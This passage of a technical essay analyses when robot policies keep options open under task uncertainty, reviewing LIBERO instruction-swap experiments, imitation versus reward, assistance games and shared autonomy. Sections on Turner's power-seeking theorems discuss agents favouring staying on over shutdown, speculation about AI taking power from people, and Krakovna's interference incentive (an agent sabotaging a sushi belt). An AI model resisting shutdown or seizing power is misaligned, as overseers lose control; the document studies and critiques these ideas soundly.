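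$$H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(a \mid v) \;\le\; H(a \mid v, \ell) + \epsilon.$$

A policy that ignores the instruction can therefore come within $\epsilon$ of the best loss. If every training scene has only one instruction, a policy that follows the instruction and one that follows the scene fit the demonstrations equally well. The bound doesn't determine which of them training will produce, or what either will do when instruction and scene disagree. So Lian and colleagues go too far in arguing that, when the entropy vanishes, a model can't learn to depend on the instruction beyond what the scene already conveys.

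The scene also includes the robot's arm. Even in LIBERO-Goal, once the gripper is next to the bowl, the picture shows which task the demonstrator was probably doing. The instruction matters most at the start of an episode, before the arm has moved towards anything.

### When the instruction and the scene disagree

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested what a trained policy does when the scene and the instruction disagree. They started the policy in the scene for one task, gave it the instruction for another task that was possible in that scene, and recorded which task it completed. The first policy they tested was OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA.

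On LIBERO-Goal, the model carried out the new instruction in 97% of episodes. On LIBERO-Object, where each target comes with its own set of surrounding objects, it carried out the new instruction in at most 1% of episodes and the scene's usual task in at least 97%, even though the instruction named another object in plain view. A single version trained on all the suites behaved much the same.

Another model, π0.5, also followed 97% of the new instructions on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Object, it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. The instruction was redundant in training for both models, so redundancy alone can't explain why one ignored it and the other sometimes followed it.

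Xie and Alanwar then tried to make the instruction redundant by fine-tuning OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The policy never learned to use the square. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. When they replaced the instruction with gibberish, the policy completed the task indicated by the square only 7–8% of the time. They argue that the model could already read instructions, so it could fit the demonstrations without the square.

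A trainer can supply a perfect label and still get a policy that doesn't use it. In a test of option value, replacing a clear instruction with a vague one creates no uncertainty for a policy that takes its task from the scene. An experimenter should first swap the instructions, as Xie and Alanwar did, to check that the policy responds to them.

### Imitation and reward when the label is missing

The policies in these experiments did not keep their options open when the instruction was missing. Chen and colleagues explain why. With $o$ for the camera images, $s$ for the state of the robot's joints and $\kappa$ for the goal, a policy that imitates without instructions learns the mixture

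$$p(a \mid o, s) = \sum_\kappa p(a \mid o, s, \kappa)\, p(\kappa \mid o, s).$$

In effect, the policy picks a goal according to its probability and then acts as a demonstrator with that goal would. This is Thompson sampling, which Ortega and colleagues predicted for networks that imitate informed experts. Once the arm has moved towards the bowl, the image resembles those in demonstrations of bowl tasks, so the policy probably treats its own random choice as evidence of the task and continues towards the bowl.

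The success rates fit this account closely. A policy that picked one of the ten goals at random and carried it out as reliably as the version with instructions would succeed 9.6% of the time, and the measured rate was 9.2%. For Lian and colleagues' model, the same calculation gives 9.7%, and the measured rate was 9.8%. A policy that hovered between the objects would have had a success rate close to zero.

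Chen and colleagues describe their policy as committing to a random goal, but an overall rate near 10% would also fit a policy that always committed to the same task. Xie and Alanwar saw something similar when they gave gibberish to policies trained with instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT defaulted to one task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it.

This isn't evidence against the theory of option value, for two reasons. First, nobody disclosed the task later in the episode, so waiting would have been useless. Second, the policies learned to match demonstrations and never received a reward for their own results. In the four-room house, that second difference would have a large effect:

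| When the robot learns its room | Imitates experts who knew the room | Best policy for reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 |
| After the first step | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Never | 0.25 | 0.4 |

A robot trained with rewards can learn to use the hall and the shelf, which the informed experts never use, if it tries them. What a robot learns by imitation depends on what the demonstrators knew. If they, like the robot, had heard which room was meant only after their first step, good demonstrators would have waited in the hall, and an imitator would have learned to do the same.

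Imitation also makes it hard for a policy to switch tasks partway through an episode. *DeRail* (2026) reports that on LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the new task 90.0% of the time when the instruction changed at step 10, but only 34.4% when it changed at step 25. The arm often kept moving towards an object from some other task. Demonstrations rarely show a robot approaching one object and then leaving it for another, so the policy has few examples to copy.

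The first instruction was clear in these tests, so the task was not hidden and the robot had good reason to start moving. Without retraining the policy, *DeRail* compared the action the policy chose under the new instruction with the actions it would have chosen under competing ones, and pushed the robot's movement further in the direction of the difference. This raised success after a change at step 25 from 34.4% to 44.4%. Physical limits therefore don't explain all the late failures. In at least some cases, the robot could still have completed the new task, but the policy without this adjustment failed to switch to it.

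Reward training doesn't guarantee better behaviour if the label is always present in training and goes missing only afterwards, because no training episode then rewards or penalises what the policy does with a blank label. The policy might fall back on a default task, as OpenVLA-OFT did, or linger in the hall, as the QMDP controller did. To teach it when the hall is worthwhile, the trainer would have to include episodes in which the label is missing at first and arrives while the robot can still use it.

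## Why a policy that knows its task may still keep options open

If a robot is told before it moves that its task is to reach the kitchen, keeping the study within reach doesn't help with that task. The robot may still go through the hall because it is the only way to the kitchen, because another task will follow this one, or because it learned to take the hall in episodes where it had no task label. All three would look like keeping options open to someone who saw only which way the robot went from the front door.

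### Steps that many tasks share

Suppose the owner bricks up the outside doors of the kitchen, the study and the bedroom, so that the robot can reach them only through the hall. The attic keeps its outside door, which is its only entrance. The robot has time for two moves. From the hall it can enter one of the three rooms or use the shelf, but it can't reach the attic. The rewards are the same as before, including the 0.1 penalty for entering the hall.

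| First move | Told kitchen, study or bedroom | Told attic | Told after the first step | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic door | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shelf | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hall | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.3 |

A robot that knows its task at the start should use the hall for three of its four tasks and skip it for the attic. If it learns its task only after the first step, it should always use the hall, even though it will have to settle for the shelf if the task is the attic.

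A well-trained labelled policy would therefore visit the hall at a rate of 75%, with each visit just a step on the way to a known room. Because the hall is useful for many tasks, an experimenter who counted these visits might wrongly conclude that training on many tasks had taught the policy to stay flexible.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of "three tasks in four". They fix an environment and ask how many reward functions make one action better than another. They start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, a collection they call the function's *orbit*.

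If we ignore the shelf and the penalty, four different rewards can be arranged among the four rooms in 24 ways. When the highest reward is in the attic, swapping it with the reward in the kitchen, study or bedroom puts it behind the hall. Each of the 6 arrangements that favour the attic therefore has three counterparts that favour the hall. No two of the 6 share a counterpart, so 18 arrangements favour the hall.

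The theorem closest to this case concerns agents that maximise their long-run average reward, which a short detour does not change. Suppose that two actions lead to separate sets of places where the agent could settle, and that swapping some states turns the second set into part of the first. Then in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. The three-to-one ratio comes from a stronger theorem in Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

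Turner and colleagues apply their result to shutdown. An agent that has been switched off is stuck in one state, while a running agent can usually settle in many others. Most reward functions, counted this way, therefore favour staying on. They illustrate this with Pac-Man when a ghost is to the left. Going right is better under most reward functions, although few of these resemble the game's actual score.

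None of this requires the agent to be unsure of its task, since each policy counted is optimal for one known reward function. Turner's 2022 thesis says that the results don't depend on uncertainty about the reward function, but this refers to the uncertainty of the person analysing the agent. In the altered house, the theorem therefore applies to the two columns where the robot knows its task at the start, and doesn't determine what a robot should do while it waits to be told.

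High POWER also does not guarantee that a place is worth visiting. In the original house, the robot could reach every room from the hall, yet the direct door was better by 0.1 on every known task. Turner and colleagues give another example, in which the route with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions. POWER is an average, so a few very large gains can raise it, whereas counting the reward functions that do better on a route ignores the size of each gain.

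### Telling shared steps from option value

The attic episodes separate the two causes. When the task is the attic, a well-trained policy that knows this from the start never enters the hall, while one that will learn it after the first step always does. An experimenter should therefore compare hall visits under early and late disclosure in attic episodes only. Across all episodes, the policy would visit the hall 75% of the time with early disclosure and 100% with late disclosure, which understates the effect of uncertainty because most of the tasks need the hall anyway.

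The attic also has to be the task often enough in training. If it were the task in one episode in a hundred, a labelled policy that always used the hall would score on average only 0.007 less than the best one. A small network might never learn to avoid such a small loss, and its visits to the hall in attic episodes would then look like keeping options open.

Another test is to lock rooms that the robot doesn't need. Suppose entering the hall carries a penalty of 0.2, and the owner permanently locks the study and the bedroom. A robot that has heard "kitchen" should still go through the hall, because the other rooms never affected its task. A robot still waiting for an announcement should switch from the hall to the shelf, because locking the two rooms lowers the hall's value to it from 0.65 to 0.35, which is less than the shelf's value.

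### When the next task is unknown

A label identifies the current task but usually not the next one. Suppose the robot is back in the original house and has been told "kitchen". If it uses the outside door, it is locked in once it has delivered the toolbox. If it goes through the hall, with the usual penalty of 0.1, it can leave by an inner door that doesn't lock.

With probability $q$, a second job follows, worth 1 and equally likely to be in any of the four rooms. The robot will learn which room when the job begins. If it is locked in the kitchen, it can do the second job only when that job is also in the kitchen, so coming through the hall adds $0.75q$ to its expected reward. This exceeds the penalty when $q$ is above about 0.13. The robot is certain of its current task, but it has option value to protect because it doesn't know the next one. (If it knew that the second job was in the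 study, it would still come through the hall, but as part of a plan for two known jobs.)

This matters only if the second job starts from wherever the first one left things. Simulators often reset the world after each episode, and training then gives the robot no reason to care whether it ends up locked in. Krakovna and colleagues, whose future-task method appeared earlier as a way to prevent needless damage, supply the missing reason with an extra reward:

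$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach goal $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to that goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal five steps away counts for 0.59 and an unreachable goal counts for 0. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that, and $\beta$ sets the weight on future tasks. A trainer who skipped the resets and scored the whole sequence of tasks would similarly reward keeping future goals reachable, without any extra term.

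The same extra reward creates the interference incentive, which Krakovna and colleagues define formally by removing the reward for the current task. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it could then earn more of the extra reward by departing from its default policy.

Their simplest example has two states, which could be an open study and a locked one. Someone is about to lock the study, and the robot can prevent this by holding the door. From the open study it can still bring about either state, but a locked study stays locked. Holding the door earns more of the extra reward whenever

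$$F(\text{open}) > (1-\gamma)\, F(\text{locked}).$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot therefore holds the door unless the next task is at least ten times as likely to require a locked study as an open one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the ratio must be at least a hundred. Equally likely future tasks are enough to create the incentive, and a higher $\gamma$ strengthens it.

They tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. An agent with no extra reward ignored the sushi and went straight to its goal. An agent with the future-task reward took a longer route in every episode to push the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. With the default-policy correction, the agent left the dish alone. When a neural network estimated the future-task values, the correction reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode.

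The correction depends on a sensible default and on when the comparison starts. In another of their examples, a robot has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Some related methods compare the robot at each step with a copy that does nothing from the previous step on. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the robot has no incentive to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the robot with a copy that has done nothing since the start of the episode. That copy never opened the door, so its vase is intact, and the robot has an incentive to close the door behind it.

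### Habits from unlabelled episodes

A policy that knows its task can also keep its options open because it learned to do so when the task was unknown. Suppose a trainer uses the original house but leaves the label blank in a share $b$ of episodes, and announces the task after the first step of those episodes. The best policy still goes to the hall only when the label is blank. While the network is learning, however, its responses to blank and labelled inputs share weights, so learning to go to the hall when the label is blank can make it go there when the label is present too.

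A small model shows how sharing a parameter across inputs can affect the policy. Let the probability of going to the hall on input $x$ be $\sigma(u + v_x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. All inputs share $u$, while $v_x$ is specific to input $x$, which is either blank or one of the four labels. If the robot doesn't go to the hall, it takes the best alternative, which is the correct room when there is a label and the shelf when there isn't. The hall scores 0.5 more than the alternative in blank episodes and 0.1 less in labelled ones.

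If every $u$ and $v_x$ starts at zero, training by gradient ascent on the average return initially changes the score $u + v_w$ for a given label $w$ at a rate proportional to

$$0.5\,b \;-\; 0.1\,(1-b) \;-\; \frac{0.1\,(1-b)}{4}.$$

The first term is the push on $u$ from blank episodes, and the second is the push on $u$ from labelled ones. The third is the push on $v_w$, which comes only from episodes with that label. The total is positive when $b$ is above 0.2, so if more than one episode in five is blank, the robot starts going to the hall more often in labelled episodes too, even though each of those visits lowers its score.

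In this model the habit is temporary. With half the episodes blank, hall visits in labelled episodes rise from 50% to a little over 70%, then decline towards zero. The fall back to 50% takes more than twice as long as the rise, because the blank episodes have a larger reward at stake. If training stopped early, the habit would remain, and it would be strongest for rare labels, which have had the fewest episodes to correct it. A real network has no single shared number like $u$, so the model shows that carry-over is possible but not how large it would be.

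Similarly, Turner and Tadepalli argue that reward changes a network's weights, and so affects its behavior in new situations, but doesn't ensure that the network will keep pursuing reward there. A habit of visiting the hall could therefore persist under labels that never appeared in training.

Success rates would not reveal such a habit. A robot that always goes through the hall of the original house still delivers the toolbox to the right room every time, but it gets a lower score. Chen, Lian and their colleagues tested robot policies with and without instructions, but they reported success rates, so their tests can't settle the question. Their policies also learned by imitation, not from reward.

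Dropping labels at random could settle whether networks carry over a habit of waiting to learn their task. One group would train with half its labels blank and the task announced after the first step. A control group would have just as many blanks but no announcement, so it would learn to use the shelf in those episodes. Both groups would then get clear labels. If the first group went to the hall more often than the control group, it would have carried over the habit, since both groups had equally many missing labels.

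### From a count of rewards to a trained policy

Several philosophers have questioned how much we can learn about real systems from the theorems about power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what such theorems, including both of Turner's, imply about the likelihood of an existential threat from AI. Thorstad's 2026 paper extends the criticism to the leading defences of instrumental convergence.

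The theorem counts reward functions but ignores how often each task comes up, so its count may not predict what a policy does. In the altered house, three of the four tasks use the hall. But if the trainer asks for the attic in 90% of episodes, a labelled policy uses the hall in only 10% of them. A policy that learns its task after the first step should go straight to the attic, which earns it 0.9 on average, against 0.36 for the hall.

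Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers are more likely to specify some than others and usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That reply is reasonable for a future system whose objective nobody knows yet. For a policy trained on a known list of tasks, though, it's better to calculate how often the hall is worth visiting directly from the training frequencies.

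In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applies standard decision theory to agents with randomly chosen desires and finds some general biases. Rational agents tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve their desires, and choices that give them more options later. These biases can conflict. If the hall's inner doors sometimes jammed, the first bias would favour the attic's reliable door and the last would favour the hall. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow admitted having "no idea" which bias would win in a particular decision. Gallow also said that the paper's probability distribution over desires was the place to object, but asked anyone who objected to say which distribution they would use instead. Anyone who expects trained systems to seek power because most goals favour it also needs to say which distribution over goals they are assuming.

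*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that without information about an agent's goals, there may also be no fact about which of two options gives it more power. The hall leads to three rooms and the attic door to one, so the hall's options include a copy of the attic door's. If the attic door also led to a workshop full of tools, neither choice would clearly contain a copy of the other, and which gave the robot more power would depend on its tasks. The paper also finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense because being able to open every door would not hurt an agent, whatever its goal, but a household robot choosing between two doors has nowhere near that much power.

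Another objection is that trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem partly answers this by replacing optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. They treat decision-making as a process that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. The process is retargetable from the attic to the rooms behind the hall if, for every setting that leads to the attic, swapping some of the rewards leads to one of those rooms instead. If there are $n$ such swaps that always produce distinct settings, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to those rooms as to the attic.

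Many imperfect methods meet this condition. One is a simple learner that tries actions at random, estimates their rewards and then picks the best one. Another, trivially, is a robot that picks one of the four rooms at random and walks there, which takes it through the hall three times in four even though it has no goal. A robot that always chooses the attic does not meet the condition. The theorem can also exclude some settings, but it counts the rest equally. If nobody would ever ask for the bedroom, for example, the ratio in the house falls from 3:1 to 2:1.

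Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure in dangerous rooms. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any reward setting they consider, so changing the reward among those settings cannot redirect it to another room. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would stay for the first room's key if the key were worth more than a sword in another room, and would leave for the sword if the values were swapped. They expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and therefore to produce more power-seeking under most reward settings. They speculate that this could lead to real systems taking power from people.

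Retargetability is convenient to test in a multitask policy because the task label can serve as the setting to vary. Researchers can swap the labels on a trained policy and see whether its choices change to match, without retraining it for each reward. Xie and Alanwar ran a similar test by swapping instructions. In their results, OpenVLA-OFT was highly retargetable on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Object its choices hardly changed with the instruction, so we could learn very little about what it does there by counting the possible instructions.

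## How much an ambiguous instruction brings back

A policy that responds to its instructions can still receive one that fits several tasks. For example, a robot might be told to "take it to the back room" in a house with two back rooms. This instruction leaves less uncertainty about the task than no instruction would, but more than a clear one would, so the hall regains some of its value.

This example uses the original house again, with outside doors that lock, a shelf worth 0.4 and a penalty of 0.1 for entering the hall. The instruction points to one room, which is right with probability $q$, and each of the other three rooms is right with probability $(1-q)/3$. With probability $r$, someone tells the robot which room is right after its first step. Otherwise the robot gets no more information.

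Before it moves, the robot's best commitment is either the named room, worth $q$, or the shelf. From the hall, it earns 1 if it hears the answer and falls back on the same commitment if it doesn't, less 0.1 in both cases:

$$r + (1-r)\max(q,\,0.4) - 0.1.$$

Subtracting the value of committing immediately gives the gain from the hall:

$$r\,\big(1 - \max(q,\,0.4)\big) - 0.1.$$

The part in brackets is the value of knowing the task, calculated after the robot has heard the instruction.

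| Chance of disclosure | $q$ up to 0.4 | $q = 0.6$ | $q = 0.8$ | $q = 0.9$ | $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 1$ | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| $r = 1/2$ | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| $r = 1/4$ | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| $r = 1/6$ | 0 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| $r = 0$ | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The hall is worth choosing until $q$ reaches 0.9 if disclosure is certain, and until $q$ reaches 0.8 if the chance of disclosure is one half. If the chance is one in six or less, the hall is never worth choosing. An instruction that is right only two times in five is no more useful than a blank one, because the shelf is still the best commitment.

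For a trained policy, the relevant $q$ is how often the instruction was right during training. But a single $q$ averages over instructions that may differ in reliability. If "kitchen" always means the kitchen but "back room" is equally likely to mean the study or the bedroom, a policy that distinguishes the two phrases should go straight to the kitchen when told "kitchen" and, if disclosure is certain, use the hall when told "back room".

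### Asking, waiting or guessing

Suppose the robot can ask which room is meant before it moves, and that asking costs $k$ and always gets a correct answer. It then earns $1-k$. With an even chance of disclosure later, the choices compare as follows:

| $q$ | Commit now | Wait in the hall | Asking is best if $k$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
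| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | never |

The value of committing is $m = \max(q, 0.4)$. Asking is better than committing when $k < 1-m$, and better than waiting when $k < (1-r)(1-m) + 0.1$. If someone is certain to clear up the instruction anyway ($r = 1$), asking only avoids the detour, so it is better than waiting only when $k < 0.1$.

The robot may also be able to ask from the hall. It can then wait for news first and ask only if none comes, which lowers its average reward by $0.1 + (1-r)k$. Asking at once lowers it by $k$, so waiting first is better when $k$ is above $0.1/r$. With $r = 0.5$, $k = 0.3$ and a $q$ of 0.4 or less, the average reward is 0.75 for waiting first and 0.70 for asking at once.

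An ambiguous instruction is harmless when the same action is best under every reading. Suppose the owner calls "take it to whoever is fixing the leak", and the leak could be under the sink or behind the dishwasher, both of which are in the kitchen. Even if the robot finds the two readings equally likely, going to the kitchen is best under each, so the value of knowing the task is zero and neither waiting nor asking can help. A robot that asked whenever it was uncertain about the meaning would waste the owner's time here.

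Readings of an instruction can also agree on the first step and differ later. If both back rooms open only off the hall, the robot should go to the hall even before it knows which room the owner meant. Much of the practical work on assistance relies on shared steps like this.

### Working out a goal from what a person does

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, studied assistants that receive no instruction and have to infer a person's goal from their actions. In their *hidden-goal MDP*, the person and the assistant take turns, and only the person knows the goal. The model specifies how the person acts under each goal, whether well or badly, so each action can be evidence about the goal. In one example, a person walks through a building while the assistant tries to open the right doors ahead of them.

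Deciding whether any assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a deterministic outcome. For general POMDPs with deterministic outcomes, the problem is only NP-complete. It is harder here because the person is unpredictable. Fern and Tadepalli describe the hard cases behind the proof as pathological. In those cases, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the end of the episode, when the assistant can no longer use the information.

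A much better guarantee holds in a restricted version of the problem where wrong help does no harm. At each step, the assistant prepares one action for the person. If the action suits the person's goal, the person takes it and the assistant scores 1. Otherwise, the person ignores it. The assistant can use a simple rule, which is to discard the goals that the person's behaviour has ruled out and then prepare the action that suits the largest share of the remaining prior probability.

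Each wrong suggestion at least halves the total prior probability of the goals not yet ruled out. A goal with prior probability $p$ can therefore lead to at most $\log_2(1/p)$ mistakes, and the expected number of mistakes is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. For four equally likely goals, the bound is 2. If an instruction names the right goal 70% of the time and the other three are equally likely, the bound falls to about 1.36. Fern and Tadepalli also construct problems with $n$ goals in which every assistant averages at least $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ mistakes, so the simple rule can't be far from the best in general.

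This assistant guesses at every step instead of waiting. It can do this because a wrong guess loses one point and leaves every later choice open, whereas a robot that guesses wrong in the four-room house gets no second attempt.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Robots that share control with a person face the same problem in continuous motion. For example, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick towards one of several objects, and the robot adds its own movements. Many earlier systems predicted a single goal and helped only once that goal was likely enough. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, instead had the robot help with all the possible goals at once, weighting each by its probability.

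Their system updates those probabilities from the joystick alone, because counting the robot's own movements would make the most likely goal look even more likely. It then picks movements with the QMDP rule, which never chooses a movement to gain information. This is a smaller drawback here than in the hall, since the person provides evidence by continuing to steer. When the hand is midway between two objects, no movement helps with both, so the robot starts to assist only as one becomes more likely. If the hand is further back, moving forward helps with both, and the robot can assist even when they are equally likely.

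In a user study, ten people with robotics experience used this system and an older, predict-first system to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the new system and used the joystick less. Yet their average willingness to use the older system was higher, at 4.9 on a seven-point scale against 4.1 for the new one, although this difference was not statistically significant. They also felt more in control with the older system. One participant disliked feeling that the new one had "a mind of its own", and another complained of unplanned motion. Those who preferred the older system often pushed against the new one's movements.

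The preference reversed on a harder task. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, recruited 23 people to steer a fork over one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to switch modes repeatedly. The hardest part, turning the fork to point down, came at the beginning.

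For 69% of the time, the predict-first system couldn't identify the goal with enough confidence, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. The other system turned the fork and moved it towards all three bites before it had identified which one the person wanted, and people using it finished the whole movement in 18.5 seconds on average. People succeeded more often with it than with the predict-first system or with no help, and they ranked it above the predict-first system. They still reported feeling less in control. A fourth condition, in which the robot chose a bite by itself, was the fastest, but one person objected that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

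Most of the benefit in the feeding task probably came from steps common to every bite rather than from option value, because a robot that knew which bite the person wanted would also have pointed the fork down first. The study still shows what an assistant loses when it does nothing because it is unsure of the goal.

A third experiment comes closer to testing commitment. The robot had to stamp four boxes while a person tied a ribbon around each, and the two couldn't work on the same box at once. One version of the robot predicted the person's next box, committed to a different one once it was 50% confident, and didn't reconsider. Another kept adjusting as the person moved. Of the 28 people recruited, 21 provided usable distance measurements. The adjusting robot never came within 8 centimetres of the person's hand, while the committing robot did so 0.44% of the time. But the job took 65.9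 seconds with the adjusting robot and 60.6 with the committing one. The two versions used different motion planners, so the extra time can't be attributed to flexibility alone.

### When the evidence conflicts

Evidence about a task can also be clear but contradictory. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give the example of Alice, who asks for avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A system that learns from her words becomes confident she wants toast, and one that learns from her choices becomes confident she wants cake, so at least one of them is wrong.

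Bayes' rule would normally combine the two sources by multiplying their likelihoods. But if each source almost rules out the rewards the other supports, the product is very low for every possible reward, and rescaling it can produce nonsense. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose falling back on a broader belief that covers both rewards and some of the possibilities between them.

Acting on the average of the rewards can lead to an unwanted compromise. In another of their examples, an assistant must book Alice one of four flights: \$1 for 9 hours, \$2 for 5 hours, \$6 for 2 hours or \$9 for 1 hour. Alice says that she wants the shortest flight, which suggests a penalty of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest the reverse. The \$9 flight is best under the first reward and the \$1 flight is best under the second, each with a score of −18. The \$2 flight is best under their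 equal average, with a score of −35, but is not the best under either reward alone. If one of the two rewards is right, knowing which would raise the average score by 17 points, so the assistant should ask before it books unless asking lowers the score by more than that.

Their method for preserving options builds on attainable utility preservation, described earlier. For each action $a$, it measures the average loss in what the agent could still achieve, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

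$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max\big(Q_w(s,\varnothing) - Q_w(s,a),\; 0\big)\big].$$

The agent then picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on lost options. The earlier method included the penalty in the reward, so it discouraged any plan that would eventually have a large impact. Applying the penalty only when choosing the next action lets the agent start such a plan and pause before the step that destroys its options.

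They illustrate this with a simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into dough and then dough into cake or toast, or it can turn the flour directly into pasta. If only cake or toast might be wanted, it should make the dough and stop there. If pasta might be wanted too, it should keep the flour. Two ways of combining the same pair of rewards can therefore lead to different first actions. Under one of their methods, which considers only mixtures of the behaviour that the two rewards produce, the agent made dough. Under another, which also allows for separate mistakes in how each reward values each food, it kept the flour. Which choice is right depends on how the rewards went wrong, and we can't tell that from the conflict between them.

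The pausing rule has no term for the chance of getting more information. We can apply it to the four-room house, taking $Q$ from the average reward and using the usual settings of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.98$. Entering the named room scores $q - 0.98(1-q)$ and doing nothing scores $0.98q$, so the robot stays put until $q$ exceeds 0.98, even if nobody will ever tell it more. They intend the agent to seek information when it pauses, but they tested only the pausing.

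### Learning from weak hints

So far we have assumed that the robot knows how reliable its instructions are, but a learner has to discover this while learning what to do. Without hints, the number of training episodes it needs can grow exponentially with the number of tasks. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a weak hint at the start of each episode removes this difficulty.

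They measure the strength of the hint with a number $\alpha$. If two beliefs about the task differ, the hints that they predict must differ by at least a fraction $\alpha$ as much. For an instruction that names the right one of four rooms with probability $q$, and each wrong room equally often, this gives

$$\alpha = \frac{4q-1}{3}.$$

The value is 0 when the instruction is a random guess and 1 when it is always right. With $M$ tasks, $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$, Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best average return after a number of episodes on the order of

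$$\frac{M^8 H^4 S A}{\alpha^6 \epsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, one of which depends on the number of candidate models. The number of tasks no longer appears as an exponent. A hint can therefore help a learner even when it is useless for choosing an action. An instruction that is right 40% of the time doesn't change the robot's best first move, but it has an $\alpha$ of 0.2, so the guarantee applies. The guarantee is expensive, since $1/\alpha^6$ is then 15,625, against about 21 for an instruction that is right 70% of the time.

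The reason an instruction is unreliable also matters. If the owner always uses "back room" for both the study and the bedroom, the two tasks produce identical hints. Then $\alpha$ is 0 and the guarantee disappears, even though $q$ is 0.5. Instructions are easier to learn from when the owner occasionally says the wrong room than when the owner always uses the same phrase for both tasks.

Even with useful hints, learning is slower than usual. In many problems, a learner's total shortfall over $N$ episodes grows like $\sqrt{N}$. Kwon and colleagues prove that here it must grow at least like $N^{2/3}$ in the worst case, unless the learner accepts needing exponentially many episodes, and their algorithm matches this rate. At this rate, reducing the average shortfall per episode to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many episodes, instead of 100 times as many.

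The proof uses a problem in which some hints almost identify the task and one hint leaves many tasks equally likely. To learn efficiently what to do after the uninformative hint, the learner has to experiment in episodes with informative hints, where it already knows an action that probably scores well. In the house example, the learner would have to try unfamiliar routes on days when the owner had clearly said "kitchen".

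### Assistants with many possible goals

Until recently, most assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than $10^{400}$. The assistant tries to help a person build a house in Minecraft from a blueprint that only the person can see. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores 1, and each incorrect one loses 1.

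PPO, the standard algorithm, could easily train a policy to build a known house. When the house was hidden, a PPO assistant with memory built 0% of it, and the best of several modified versions built about 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that most placements early in training were wrong and lost points, so the policy settled on building almost nothing. It hardly helped later in the episode either, when the person's work had made the design much clearer, so its inaction was not a way of keeping its options open, though it could look like one.

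The paper's own method separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One network predicts the hidden blueprint and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan during training. The resulting assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. They particularly liked how the new assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest.

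This game gives an assistant little reason to hold back, because removing a wrong block regains the point lost by placing it. Some early work, such as digging the foundation, also requires very little knowledge of the design. The results show that reinforcement learning can train a useful assistant under enormous uncertainty about the goal, but not how it would act before an irreversible step.

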